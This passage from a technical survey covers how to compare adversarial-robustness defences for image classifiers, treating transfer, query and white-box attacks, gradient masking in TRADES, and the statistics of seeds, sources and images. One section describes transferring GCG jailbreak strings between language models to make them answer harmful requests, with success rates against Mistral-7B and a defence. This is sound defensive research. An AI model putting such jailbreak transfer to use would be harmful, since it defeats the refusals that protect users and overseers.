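Maho and colleagues report that an attacker who picks a source network at random has almost a 50% chance of doing worse than with a query attack. Even these scores favour transfer attacks, because they are calculated as if the attacker knew exactly how far to move each image. In practice, finding that distance takes a few queries to the target.

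A small PiT network transferred well to every target, and DPN68b was always a poor source. Sources from the target's own architecture family usually did well, though EfficientNet-B0 was a better source against one MixNet than another MixNet was. The best source also varied from image to image, and even the best overall choice was typically the strongest for only about 60% of the images. Changing the source can therefore change which images two defences disagree on, even if the overall gap between the defences stays the same.

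Combining sources reduces the dependence on any one source. With DI, attacking three random sources together scored 0.43, much closer to the score for the best available source than to that for a typical one. Maho and colleagues also developed a way to choose a source for each image, by sending 200 ordinary images to the target and testing candidate examples on the attacker's other networks. This method raised the single-source score for DI from −0.16 to 0.40.

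The choice of source network also affects comparisons between attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that replacing the usual source, an undefended ResNet-50, can produce a high success rate even when the rest of the test is unchanged. Some of the progress credited to a new attack could therefore come from a better source.

### The same dependence in language models

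Attacks on language models depend on the source too. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They used a gradient method called GCG to find a string of text that makes one model comply, then tried the same string on others. Their main test set has 2,000 attacks, built from about 100 harmful requests on each of 20 source models. They applied all of them to five target models, before and after adding their defence. On two of the targets, they also tested four rival defences against the full set, so every defence was tested on attacks from the same sources.

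Without any defence, the success rate against one target, Mistral-7B, ranged from 23% for attacks built on Vicuna-7B to 47% for attacks built on Qwen-1.5-7B. White-box attacks, built on Mistral-7B itself, succeeded 77% of the time. The choice of requests probably can't explain all of the variation between the other sources. Among the 18 that supplied exactly 100 attacks, success rates had a standard deviation of 6.7 points, compared with about 4.8 expected by chance (chi-square test, p ≈ 0.01).

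Transfer was asymmetric here as well. In a larger matrix of sources and targets, attacks from Mistral-7B succeeded 72% of the time against NeuralChat, a model derived from it, but attacks from NeuralChat succeeded only 25% of the time against Mistral-7B. With the new defence, no source had more than three successes against Mistral-7B. A test that used only Vicuna-7B as the source would have shown a reduction of 23 points, compared with 46 for one that used only Qwen-1.5-7B.

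## Why a white-box winner can lose under black-box attack

Changing the source model can change how defences rank under transfer attacks. Moving from white-box to black-box attacks changes the test far more, and the two tests can rank the same defences differently even when both results are correct.

### White-box accuracy as a floor

An ideal white-box attack would find an adversarial example for an image whenever one exists within ε. If the network still gets the image right, there is no such example, and no black-box attack with the same ε can fool the network on that image either. Accuracy under an ideal white-box attack, F, is therefore a floor for accuracy under black-box attack, a. Clean accuracy, C, is close to a ceiling, because an attack rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one:

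$$F \le a \lesssim C$$

The floors do not determine the order above them. Suppose defence A keeps 52% accuracy under the ideal white-box attack and 78% under a black-box attack, while defence B keeps 50% and 80%. Let m be the share of images that have an adversarial example which the black-box attack misses. Then a = F + m, so m is 26 points for A and 30 for B, and

$$a_A - a_B = (F_A - F_B) + (m_A - m_B) = 2 - 4 = -2$$

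B has slightly more images with adversarial examples, but the black-box attack misses more of them. With 10,000 test images, both gaps would be significant even in the unpaired test (z = 2.8 and 3.5), so a reversal like this need not be due to chance.

White-box results guarantee that defence A will beat defence B under black-box attack only if A's white-box accuracy is higher than B's clean accuracy. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks often have around 50% white-box accuracy and 85% clean accuracy, which leaves plenty of room for the order to change.

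Real white-box attacks also miss some adversarial examples, so measured white-box accuracy can be higher than the true worst-case accuracy. If an attack misses more of them on A than on B, A's white-box lead may not reflect higher worst-case accuracy.

### When a black-box attack does more damage

Carlini and colleagues turn the floor argument into a diagnostic rule that transfer and query attacks should succeed less often than white-box ones. They recommend checking this on individual images as well as on average, because there should be very few images where only the black-box attack succeeds.

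When a black-box attack succeeds where the white-box attack failed, the usual reason is gradient masking, though the white-box attack may have had too few steps or a poor step size. Carlini and colleagues advise examining the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded, to find out why the white-box attack failed and improve it. The original white-box score is no longer evidence that the defence is better than its rivals, although the defence may still be better.

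In the meantime, a researcher can combine the attacks by counting an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them. If $c_k(x_i)$ is 1 when the network gets image i right under attack k, the combined accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_k c_k(x_i)$$

Combined accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, can be much lower than accuracy under the strongest single attack. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but succeed on entirely different images, the combined accuracy is 20%. Carlini and colleagues prefer this measure to statements that defence A is better against one attack and defence B against another.

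Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a weak black-box attack does less damage than almost any white-box one. Carlini and colleagues also warn that query attacks tend to do badly against defences that are random at test time, so such a defence can pass even if its gradients are misleading.

Tramèr and colleagues explain how training can produce gradient masking. A network trained on single-step attacks can lower its loss by becoming robust, or by bending the loss surface near each image so that a single step misses adversarial examples that still exist. The network's weights affect both its answers and the attacks it trains on, so training can settle on weights that make those attacks weaker.

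The defended Inception v3 in Tramèr and colleagues' crossed comparison came from an earlier study by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. It kept 73.4% accuracy under a single-step attack computed from its own gradient, but only 63.7% when the same attack was computed from an undefended Inception v4, which breaks the rule by almost ten points. Tramèr and colleagues then added a small random step before computing the gradient, to move away from the sharply curved part of the loss surface around the image, and white-box accuracy fell to 35.2%. Two gradient steps without the random one left accuracy at 41.7%, so for this network a random first step strengthened the attack more than a gradient first step did.

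The defended network's gradients were larger on average than those of an undefended Inception v3 (0.17 compared with 0.10), but they pointed in the wrong direction. The cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for the undefended network and 0.02 for the defended one.

### Two TRADES networks from one recipe

Gradient masking can also appear in some training runs of a defence and not in others. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a TRADES weight of 3. Two networks that differed only in their seed gave these accuracies:

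| Attack | Access | Regular seed | Unstable seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | White-box | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD-CE | White-box | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD-DLR | White-box | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | White-box | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square | Query | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack (the last four combined) | Both | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network is 4.3 points ahead under ten-step PGD and 12.1 points behind under Square. If each figure comes from 10,000 images, the unpaired z is about 7 under PGD and 22 under Square, so the choice of images can't explain either gap.

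The unstable network is also behind under the other three white-box attacks, two of which are improved versions of PGD. It led only under a weak attack, so a stronger white-box test would have corrected the ranking without any black-box test. But none of those three attacks got the network below 18.85%, and only a query attack showed how vulnerable it was.

The regular network also breaks the diagnostic rule, but only by 0.15 points, and the first improved attack removes the violation. Such a small difference suggests that ten steps of PGD were slightly too few.

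Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square. They trained ten networks at each setting. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100:

| TRADES weight | Batch 128, learning rate 0.01 | Batch 128, learning rate 0.05 | Batch 128, learning rate 0.1 | Batch 256, learning rate 0.1 | Batch 512, learning rate 0.1 |
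|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a weight of 3, increasing the batch size from 256 to 512 images cut the failures from seven to none, which is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.003). But no failures in ten runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%.

Failures were rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs failed at a weight of 1 and none of six at weights of 3 and 6. The TRADES network in Zhang and colleagues' black-box comparison also had a weight of 1, but a different architecture. Their transfer attacks showed no sign of masking, since they did much less damage than white-box PGD, but attacks that weak could easily have missed it.

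Li and colleagues trace the problem to the TRADES loss, which compares the network's output on an attacked image with its output on the clean image rather than with the correct label. A network can reduce this loss by making the training attack fail. In some epochs of an unstable run, the network was more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones.

To detect masking during training, they measured how far each attack was from finishing. If an attack starts at $x^0$ and stops at $x^k$, and g is the gradient of the loss at $x^k$, the measure is

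$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, g\rangle$$

The first term is the largest rise in loss that the final gradient predicts for any permitted change. The second is the part of that rise the attack has already achieved. A value near zero means the attack has gone as far as the gradient suggests, and a high value means it stopped short because the loss surface is rough. In one unstable run, the value jumped at epoch 102, while accuracy under PGD barely changed.

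Some runs recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding noise to the first ten batches of an epoch whenever the measure had crossed a threshold in the previous epoch. With the same seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of regular runs, while accuracy under ten-step PGD, a weaker attack, fell from 27.63% to 24.50%.

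A researcher who trains several networks and keeps the one with the best PGD accuracy will therefore tend to choose one with masked gradients. Running Square on every candidate, even on only a few hundred images each, would catch failures this large.

### Weak transfer leaves clean accuracy in charge

A white-box winner can also lose when none of the defences has misleading gradients. If a transfer attack fools the defences on almost no images, they rank in nearly the same order as on clean images, where a robust network often has lower accuracy. For instance, the TRADES network with a weight of 6 would probably have lost the common-source comparison that the less robust network won.

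Modern transfer attacks can be this weak against defended networks. *RobustBlack*, revised in February 2026, tested ImageNet networks with ε = 4 and mostly undefended sources. These success rates are for two networks with the same plain adversarial training:

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 50.53% | 43.84% |
| MI-FGSM (transfer) | 1.28% | 1.68% |
| Admix (transfer) | 1.68% | 2.68% |
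| LGV (transfer) | 2.27% | 2.92% |
| Square (query) | 20.58% | 16.05% |

ResNet-50 is more robust than ResNet-18 under AutoAttack and Square, but all ten pure transfer attacks succeed less often against ResNet-18, by 0.16 to 1.00 percentage points. These ten results are weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because the attacks used the same 5,000 images and similar sources.

ResNet-50 ranks first again when the networks are compared by accuracy. Its robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard is 34.96%, compared with 25.32% for ResNet-18. Together with the AutoAttack success rates, these figures imply clean accuracies of about 62% and 51%. Under MI-FGSM, accuracy would be about 61% for ResNet-50 and 50% for ResNet-18, but almost all of that 11-point lead was already there in clean accuracy.

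A researcher can recognise this situation by comparing accuracy under attack with clean accuracy. If the attack lowers accuracy by only a point or two for both networks, the researcher needs a stronger source, usually a defended one, to separate them.

### A source that resembles one of the defences

In the invented example, the black-box attack missed more of B's adversarial examples than of A's. One reason could be that the source model resembles A. Fenaux and colleagues found this effect when they compared defended and undefended source models.

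*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* adds that similar training can matter more than similar architecture. Attacks transferred poorly between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, but better between adversarially trained networks with different architectures. The pattern also held for purifiers, defences that clean an image before passing it to a classifier. At ε = 4, perturbations built through one diffusion-based purifier fooled a varied group of other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which may have helped the attack, although some other pairs of purifiers with a shared classifier showed little transfer.

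The same study divides the transfer success rate by the target's white-box success rate, because some targets are harder to fool than others. If every error counts as a success, the ratio in the invented example is 22/48 = 0.46 for A and 20/50 = 0.40 for B. The source therefore exposes a larger share of A's weaknesses than of B's. A ratio above 1 would break the diagnostic rule and mean the white-box figure is unreliable.

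*RobustBlack* reports a much larger reversal. One defence, which combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one to recover some clean accuracy, ranks second on the study's leaderboard with 58.50% robust accuracy. But seven of the black-box attacks succeeded more often against it than against networks with plain adversarial training, whose robust accuracy is at most 38.14%. The study suggests that the ordinary network makes the defence vulnerable, because the attacks were generated on ordinary networks.

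That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In a separate measurement on 1,000 images, the gradients of defended targets aligned more closely with the gradients of defended sources than with those of undefended sources, even across very different architectures. A researcher who suspects a mismatch can measure the cosine similarity between source and target gradients, or repeat the comparison with a defended source and see whether the ranking of the defences changes.

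### Defences trained against particular sources

Some defences are designed to lower transfer success by training the network on attacks built on other networks. Tramèr and colleagues introduced ensemble adversarial training to fix the masking they had found, because a network cannot weaken those attacks by changing its own loss surface.

They trained two Inception v3 networks in this way on ImageNet. They compared these with an ordinary Inception v3 and with the single-step network from the earlier study, attacking each on 10,000 images with ε = 16. The transfer column gives the lowest accuracy under any of 20 attacks built on networks that had played no part in training:

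| Training | No attack | Single-step white-box | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Single-step adversarial | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Ensemble, two outside networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Ensemble, three outside networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |

The ensemble network with three outside sources is 16.7 points behind the network with single-step adversarial training in the white-box test, but 7.4 points ahead under transfer attack. Much of the white-box gap comes from the single-step network's masked gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found similar error rates for both kinds of training when the attack began with a random step.

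The two ensemble networks also swap ranks under transfer attack. Their white-box gap is large, but their transfer gap is only 0.6 points, with an unpaired z of 0.9, which is close to a tie.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that robustness to the training attacks carries over to a future attack if that attack is not much stronger on average. Their best network, an Inception ResNet, kept at least 73.0% accuracy under all 20 transfer attacks and won the first round of a 2017 competition. Later attacks were stronger, and one from 2020, which exploits the shortcuts between layers in a residual network, reduced the Inception ResNet's accuracy to 22%.

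Tramèr and colleagues described the networks' black-box robustness as "strong" in the abstract of an early version, and later changed the word to "stronger". In an April 2020 addendum, they wrote that multi-step adversarial training had become practical on ImageNet and had superseded their method against both white-box and black-box attacks.

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) makes the narrower aim explicit. It assumes that the attacker can download public networks but cannot train a new one or send many queries to the target. The attacker must then choose from a finite list of pairs, each with one public network and one attack algorithm, and the defender can train against a sample of them.

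They first treated this as a game with four sources and four defended networks, each trained against one source. If both sides chose at random in the best possible proportions, the defender would average 73.0% accuracy. A single network trained against all four sources reached at least 90.4% accuracy against each.

For the full test they combined 24 public networks with 11 algorithms to make 264 attacks, and scored each defence by the most damaging one. The CIFAR-10 results show how much the ranking depends on the attacker's access:

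| Test | PubDef | Best white-box defence with the same architecture |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% | 85.3% |
| Worst of 264 transfer attacks | 88.6% | 68.8% |
| Square, 1,000 queries | 8.8% | 67.3% |
| Square, 1,000 queries, with random noise added | 79.8% | 78.9% |

With enough steps, white-box PGD reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. Its 19.8-point lead under transfer attack is still real within the assumed threat model, and covers 260 attacks that PubDef had not trained on. With random noise added to its inputs, PubDef also looks competitive under query attack. However, its slightly higher accuracy there comes from a test with only 1,000 queries, and noise can disrupt the Square attack without removing the adversarial examples.

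PubDef's training sources came from four groups: ordinary networks, two kinds of adversarially trained network, and networks trained to handle everyday image corruption. Leaving out the corruption group lowered worst-case accuracy by 31.7 points, and leaving out one of the adversarially trained groups lowered it by 28.5. Its robustness therefore depends on which kinds of source it was trained against. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough money could train a private source and might get past the defence. Testing a defence like this requires sources from outside the training groups, as well as white-box and query attacks.

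### Transfer and query attacks can disagree

PubDef's results also show that a defence can be robust to one type of black-box attack, transfer or query, but not the other. *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, presented at AAAI 2026, produced the same conflict by changing ordinary training settings, without adversarial training.

The study's explanation concerns the smoothness of the loss surface. Sources trained in the usual way tend to be smooth, and their attacks transfer best to smooth targets. A lower learning rate gives a rougher target whose gradients line up less well with the sources'. But roughness also brings adversarial examples closer. If an attack must raise the loss by c, the gradient is g and the greatest curvature is σ, the size of the necessary change δ is at least

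$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

so a higher σ weakens the guarantee. A query attack searches the target directly and can find those closer examples, whatever the source's gradients look like.

The transfer attack used ten sources together, and the query attack was Square with 500 queries. These are the results for single ResNets:

| Data set | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
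|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| ImageNet | 0.001 | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |

Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks and reduced it against query attacks on both data sets. It also lowered clean accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on ImageNet, about as much as the drop under query attack. A worse classifier may therefore explain part of that drop, but it can't explain the gain under transfer attack.

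Networks trained in the ordinary way usually have almost no accuracy under strong white-box attack. The two CIFAR-10 networks would probably tie at zero in a white-box test, but one would clearly win in a transfer test and the other in a query test.

The study also searched for settings that work reasonably well against both attacks. Its best single CIFAR-10 network kept 51% accuracy under transfer attack and 30% under query attack. An adversarially trained network with nearly the same clean accuracy kept about 69% and 68%. Reversals are easy to produce among networks with little white-box robustness, but here adversarial training, a defence built for white-box attacks, did better under both transfer and query attack.

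### How well white-box results predict black-box ones

*RobustBlack* supports that last finding on a larger scale. Among nine ImageNet defences with white-box accuracies from about 25% to 60%, those that did better under AutoAttack generally also did better under black-box attack. The paper concludes that white-box robustness could serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. The *PubDef* experiments also support this. On CIFAR-10, the best white-box defence kept 68.8% accuracy under the worst transfer attack, while two ensemble methods designed to resist transfer kept 59.6% and 66.7%, even with adversarial training added.

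Even when the overall trend is strong, networks of similar robustness can often swap order. Seven of the nine networks fall into two groups: three ResNets with plain adversarial training, and four larger networks trained with much heavier data augmentation. Across all seven, the correlation between the success rates of AutoAttack and MI-FGSM is 0.90. Within the three ResNets it is −0.52, and within the four larger networks 0.22. The groups are too small to establish a correlation within either one, but the 0.90 clearly comes mostly from the difference between them. *RobustBlack* likewise reports that the trend disappears among its four most robust single networks.

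If white-box and black-box accuracy both follow bell curves with correlation r, the chance that the white-box winner loses the black-box test is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)$$

Here Δ is the white-box gap, s is the standard deviation of white-box accuracy across defences, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The nine defences have an s of about 12.5 points. For Square, which uses no source network, the correlation with AutoAttack across the same seven networks is 0.99. The table uses that figure and the 0.90 for MI-FGSM:

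| White-box gap | Chance of reversal, r = 0.90 | Chance of reversal, r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 41% | 21% |
| 5 points | 28% | 2% |
| 12.5 points | 7% | Below 0.1% |
| 25 points | 0.2% | Below 0.1% |

A two-point white-box lead therefore predicts the winner under this kind of transfer attack little better than a coin toss, even though the overall correlation is high. The estimates are rough because they rest on seven networks and one attack of each kind, and they assume that every defence scatters equally around the trend. The defence that mixes an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one lost despite a 20-point white-box lead, and PubDef won despite a white-box accuracy of zero, so the calculation is most reliable for defences that train a single network in broadly similar ways.

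## Designing a comparison that can separate two defences

Since a small white-box lead is such weak evidence about transfer attacks, a claim about transfer needs its own experiment. The most informative design is a crossed comparison with repeated training, in which the researcher trains several copies of each defence and attacks all of them from the same set of sources. The results show how much the gap between the defences varies with the training seed, the source and the test images.

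### The claim and the smallest gap that matters

Before training anything, the researcher should write down the claim, including ε, the kind of attacker and whether the claim concerns two networks or two methods. For example, the claim might be "On CIFAR-10, recipe A gives networks with higher accuracy than recipe B under transfer attacks with ε = 8 from adversarially trained sources."

Researchers should also choose the smallest gap between the defences that would matter. If defence A takes twice as long to train as defence B, a lead of half a point may not be worth having. This choice determines how large the experiment has to be, and without it nobody can later show that the two defences are equal.

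Bouthillier and colleagues suggest a threshold based on noise instead. They call defence A meaningfully better than defence B if it wins at least 75% of paired runs, which they consider typical of published improvements. Detecting an advantage of that size reliably takes 29 pairs of runs. The rule suits robust accuracy less well, because adversarially trained networks can vary so little from seed to seed that a very small lead passes. If both defences have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, A needs a lead of only 0.19 points. A threshold in accuracy points is easier to relate to a practical decision.

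### Fixing the attacks and sources in advance

A researcher who chooses the attacks after seeing the results can keep the ones that favour defence A, perhaps without meaning to. The attack settings also need to be fixed in advance. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) examines input diversity, a common addition to transfer attacks that resizes the image at random. Leaving it on by default can weaken attacks from robust source models, which makes the target models look more robust than they are.

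Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, found that running some attacks for more iterations can make them transfer worse, and they recommend plotting success against the number of iterations. They also found that DI, the earliest input-diversity attack, beat all its successors once every attack used the same number of transformed copies of the image. It is safest to tune such settings on images and target networks that are not part of the comparison.

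The list should include some unfamiliar attacks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) advise testing new defences against attacks other than the usual ones, which can give over-optimistic results. For example, DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, beat adversarial training in its original white-box tests, but Zhao and colleagues found it surprisingly vulnerable to some transfer attacks within the same perturbation limit.

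A pilot test can also show whether an attack is strong enough to be useful. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that at ε = 4, most targeted transfer attacks succeed almost 0% of the time. Such an attack would not separate two defences, however many seeds were used.

The sources should include independent copies of both defences. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that adversarial examples transfer better between networks with the same training strategy, so a copy of A is usually a harder test for A than for B. Using equal numbers of copies of A and B puts both defences at a similar disadvantage. The other sources should come from recipes that neither defence trained against. *TransferBench* tested attacks built on several sources at once in 17 settings and found that existing methods fail to generalise to the harder ones, so results from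 one convenient pairing of source and target are a poor guide to results from other pairings.

### Training the copies

The researcher then trains k copies of each defence with different seeds. They should put the same effort into choosing hyperparameters for both defences, since Bouthillier and colleagues found that this choice causes about as much variance as the initial weights do.

Ideally, every run would include a fresh search for hyperparameters. For 100 runs, that took Bouthillier and colleagues 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours when they searched once and varied everything else. The faster method was the next most precise. Varying only the initial weights did much worse. Even with many runs, the average was at best about as precise as the average of two runs with fresh searches.

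More runs help so little because the runs share too many conditions. If each run has variance V and the average correlation between runs is ρ, the variance of the mean of k runs is

$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. A transfer test with one source has the same problem. If that source happens to suit an attack on B, it will favour A in every run, however many copies the researcher trains.

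Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend giving matching runs of A and B the same seeds, so that part of the random variation cancels out when the two are compared. This may not help much if the two architectures differ, but it does no harm.

Every source then attacks every target, and the researcher saves a zero or one for each combination of defence, seed, source and image, along with the results on clean images.

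### The variance of the average gap

Let $a_{d,i,s}$ be the accuracy of copy i of defence d under attack from source s. We can treat it as a sum of five parts:

$$a_{d,i,s} = m_d + t_{d,i} + u_s + v_{d,s} + e_{d,i,s}$$

Here $m_d$ is defence $d$'s average accuracy, the quantity the researcher wants to compare. The seed shifts a copy's accuracy by $t_{d,i}$ under every source. The source shifts every target's accuracy by $u_s$, and shifts that of defence $d$ by a further $v_{d,s}$. The residual $e_{d,i,s}$ covers anything else, such as one copy doing unusually badly against one source.

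The estimated gap is the difference between the two defences' averages, each taken over all k copies and r sources. Both averages contain the same $u_s$ terms, so the shared strength of the sources cancels. If A and B had faced different sets of four sources, and source strength had a standard deviation of 5 points, variation in source strength alone would have contributed a standard error of 3.5 points to the gap.

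The variance of the average gap is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) \approx \frac{2\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k} + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{defence×source}}^2}{r} + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{residual}}^2}{kr} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{n}$$

The factor of 2 appears because A and B each contribute an independent error. Training more copies of each defence averages out the effect of the seed but doesn't reduce the defence-by-source term, because a source that works well for attacking B works well against every copy of B. Only more sources reduce that term. More copies and more sources both reduce the residual, because each pairing of a copy and a source has its own residual.

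For each image, we average each defence's scores over all copies and sources, then subtract B's average from A's. The variance of this difference across images is $\sigma_{\text{image}}^2$. All the tests use the same n images, so only adding images reduces the image term.

The formula slightly overstates the variance because a copy that happens to do well on these particular test images adds to both the measured seed variance and the image variance.

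### An invented example

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.2 points for the seed, 0.5 for defence-by-source and 0.2 for the residual. The researcher trains five copies of each defence and uses four sources. The image term is 0.1 squared points, which is its value for a single pairing when the two defences disagree on about 1,000 of 10,000 images.

| Cause | Calculation | Variance (squared points) |
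|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 2 × 0.2² / 5 | 0.016 |
| Defence-by-source | 2 × 0.5² / 4 | 0.125 |
| Residual | 2 × 0.2² / 20 | 0.004 |
| Images | – | 0.100 |
| Total | | 0.245 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.245, or about 0.5 points, so the measured gap has to be about 1 point to be significant at the 5% level. Changing the design gives these results:

| Design | Standard error | Smallest significant gap |
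|---|---|---|
| 1 seed, 1 source | 0.87 | 1.71 points |
| 5 seeds, 4 sources | 0.49 | 0.97 points |
| 50 seeds, 4 sources | 0.48 | 0.93 points |
| 5 seeds, 8 sources | 0.42 | 0.83 points |
| 5 seeds, 16 sources | 0.39 | 0.75 points |
| 5 seeds, 4 sources, four times the images | 0.41 | 0.81 points |

Training 90 more networks lowers the threshold by only 0.04 points, while adding four sources lowers it by 0.14. Extra seeds would be more useful if the seed variance were larger or the source variance smaller.

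A true gap of 0.97 points would reach significance only about half the time. The true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.4 points, to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. The design with five seeds and four sources is therefore too small to detect a one-point advantage reliably.

The calculation also treats the standard deviations as known, but they are estimated from only four sources. The 95% interval around an estimate of 0.5 runs from about 0.3 to 1.9, and if the true values were at the upper end, a gap would have to be 2.7 points to be significant. Even if the estimates are right, using a t-distribution to allow for their uncertainty raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.2 standard errors, or 1.1 points.

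A defence-by-source standard deviation of 0.5 points may be too low. In Guo and colleagues' matrix, DenseNet leads RobNet-large by an average of 0.58 points over six sources, but the standard deviation of the lead across sources is 1.2 points. That corresponds to a standard deviation of almost 0.9 points for each network. Variation between sources alone gives the average lead a standard error of 0.5 points, which is too large to tell which network is ahead.

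### An interval from the results

The paired bootstrap can estimate the interval without the formula if it resamples copies and sources as well as images. In each round, the researcher draws k copies of A and k copies of B with replacement, then r sources and n images, using the same sources and images for both defences. If the seeds were paired, the researcher draws the copies in those pairs.

With four sources, this interval tends to be too narrow. Drawing four sources with replacement usually picks at least one of them more than once, and on average it underestimates the variance between sources by a quarter. A t-test on the four gaps, one per source, is a useful check on the result.

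An average over different kinds of source also depends on how many of each kind the researcher includes. Adding ten undefended networks, for example, would move the average gap between the defences towards their difference in clean accuracy. Researchers should therefore report the gap for each kind of source alongside the average.

### Taking the strongest attack

An attacker would use whatever works best, so security researchers often judge a defence by its lowest accuracy across attacks rather than its average. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) applies this rule to each image, ranking networks by the share of images they classify correctly under every attack in AutoAttack. A "best known" column lists a lower accuracy if someone has found one with another attack.

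The rule is fair only if both defences face the same attacks. Suppose A and B are equally robust and their accuracy varies from source to source with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the lowest of four is on average 0.5 points below the mean and the lowest of eight is 0.7 below. So a defence tested against eight sources would look 0.2 points worse than one tested against four.

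The variance formula doesn't apply to a minimum. A bootstrap can recalculate the minimum in every round, but it should resample only seeds and images. The list of sources should stay fixed, because resampling four sources can't show whether a fifth would do more damage. The claim then covers only the attacks on the list.

Even the lowest accuracy measured may overestimate a defence's robustness. Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose accuracy was originally reported as 52.4% but was 18.50% under AutoAttack. Thirty restarts of the query attack Square reduced it to 7.40%. They now flag any network on which Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished.

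### Many comparisons

Ten independent tests of equally good defences have a 40% chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests. With one new defence and five rivals, each test is run at the 1% level, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.58 standard errors. Comparing every pair among ten defences takes 45 tests, which raises the threshold to 3.26 standard errors, so the gap in the invented example would have to be 1.6 points instead of 1.

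Naming one main comparison in advance avoids most of this penalty. If the researcher would claim a win under any one of several attacks or values of ε, the same correction should cover all of those tests. A claim that A wins under all of them needs no correction, because every test has to succeed.

Bouthillier and colleagues say that with hundreds of contestants, the choice of a winner is partly arbitrary, because another test set might have changed the order. They advise highlighting every method within the margin of error of the best.

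### "No difference shown" and "shown to be equal"

When the gap between two defences isn't significant, the defences may be nearly equal or the experiment may have been too small. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases. If the smallest gap that matters is 1 point, the researcher tests whether defence A's lead over defence B is below 1 point and whether B's lead over A is too. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −1 and 1.

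| Gap | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 1.7 to 3.3 | A is better by more than 1 point |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 | A is better, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 to 1.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | No difference shown |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | −0.2 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 0.7 | Equal to within 1 point |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.9 | A is better, but by less than 1 point |

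The third and fourth rows have the same gap, but only the larger experiment supports a claim of equality. With a standard error of 0.5, the measured gap would have to be below 0.18 points to show that two defences are equal to within a point.

Bouthillier and colleagues make a similar distinction using the interval around the probability that A beats B. If the interval includes 50%, they draw no conclusion. If it lies entirely below 75%, A is not meaningfully better, even if its advantage is statistically significant. To show that neither is meaningfully better, the interval would also have to lie entirely above 25%, since otherwise B might be.

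### What existing protocols control

Each published benchmark controls some of this variation. TA-Bench, from *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, comes closest to a crossed comparison. It uses each of ten ImageNet networks as the source of attacks on the others, with 5,000 images that every target classifies correctly before the attack. The 2023 conference version includes 10 networks, and the current version includes 25.

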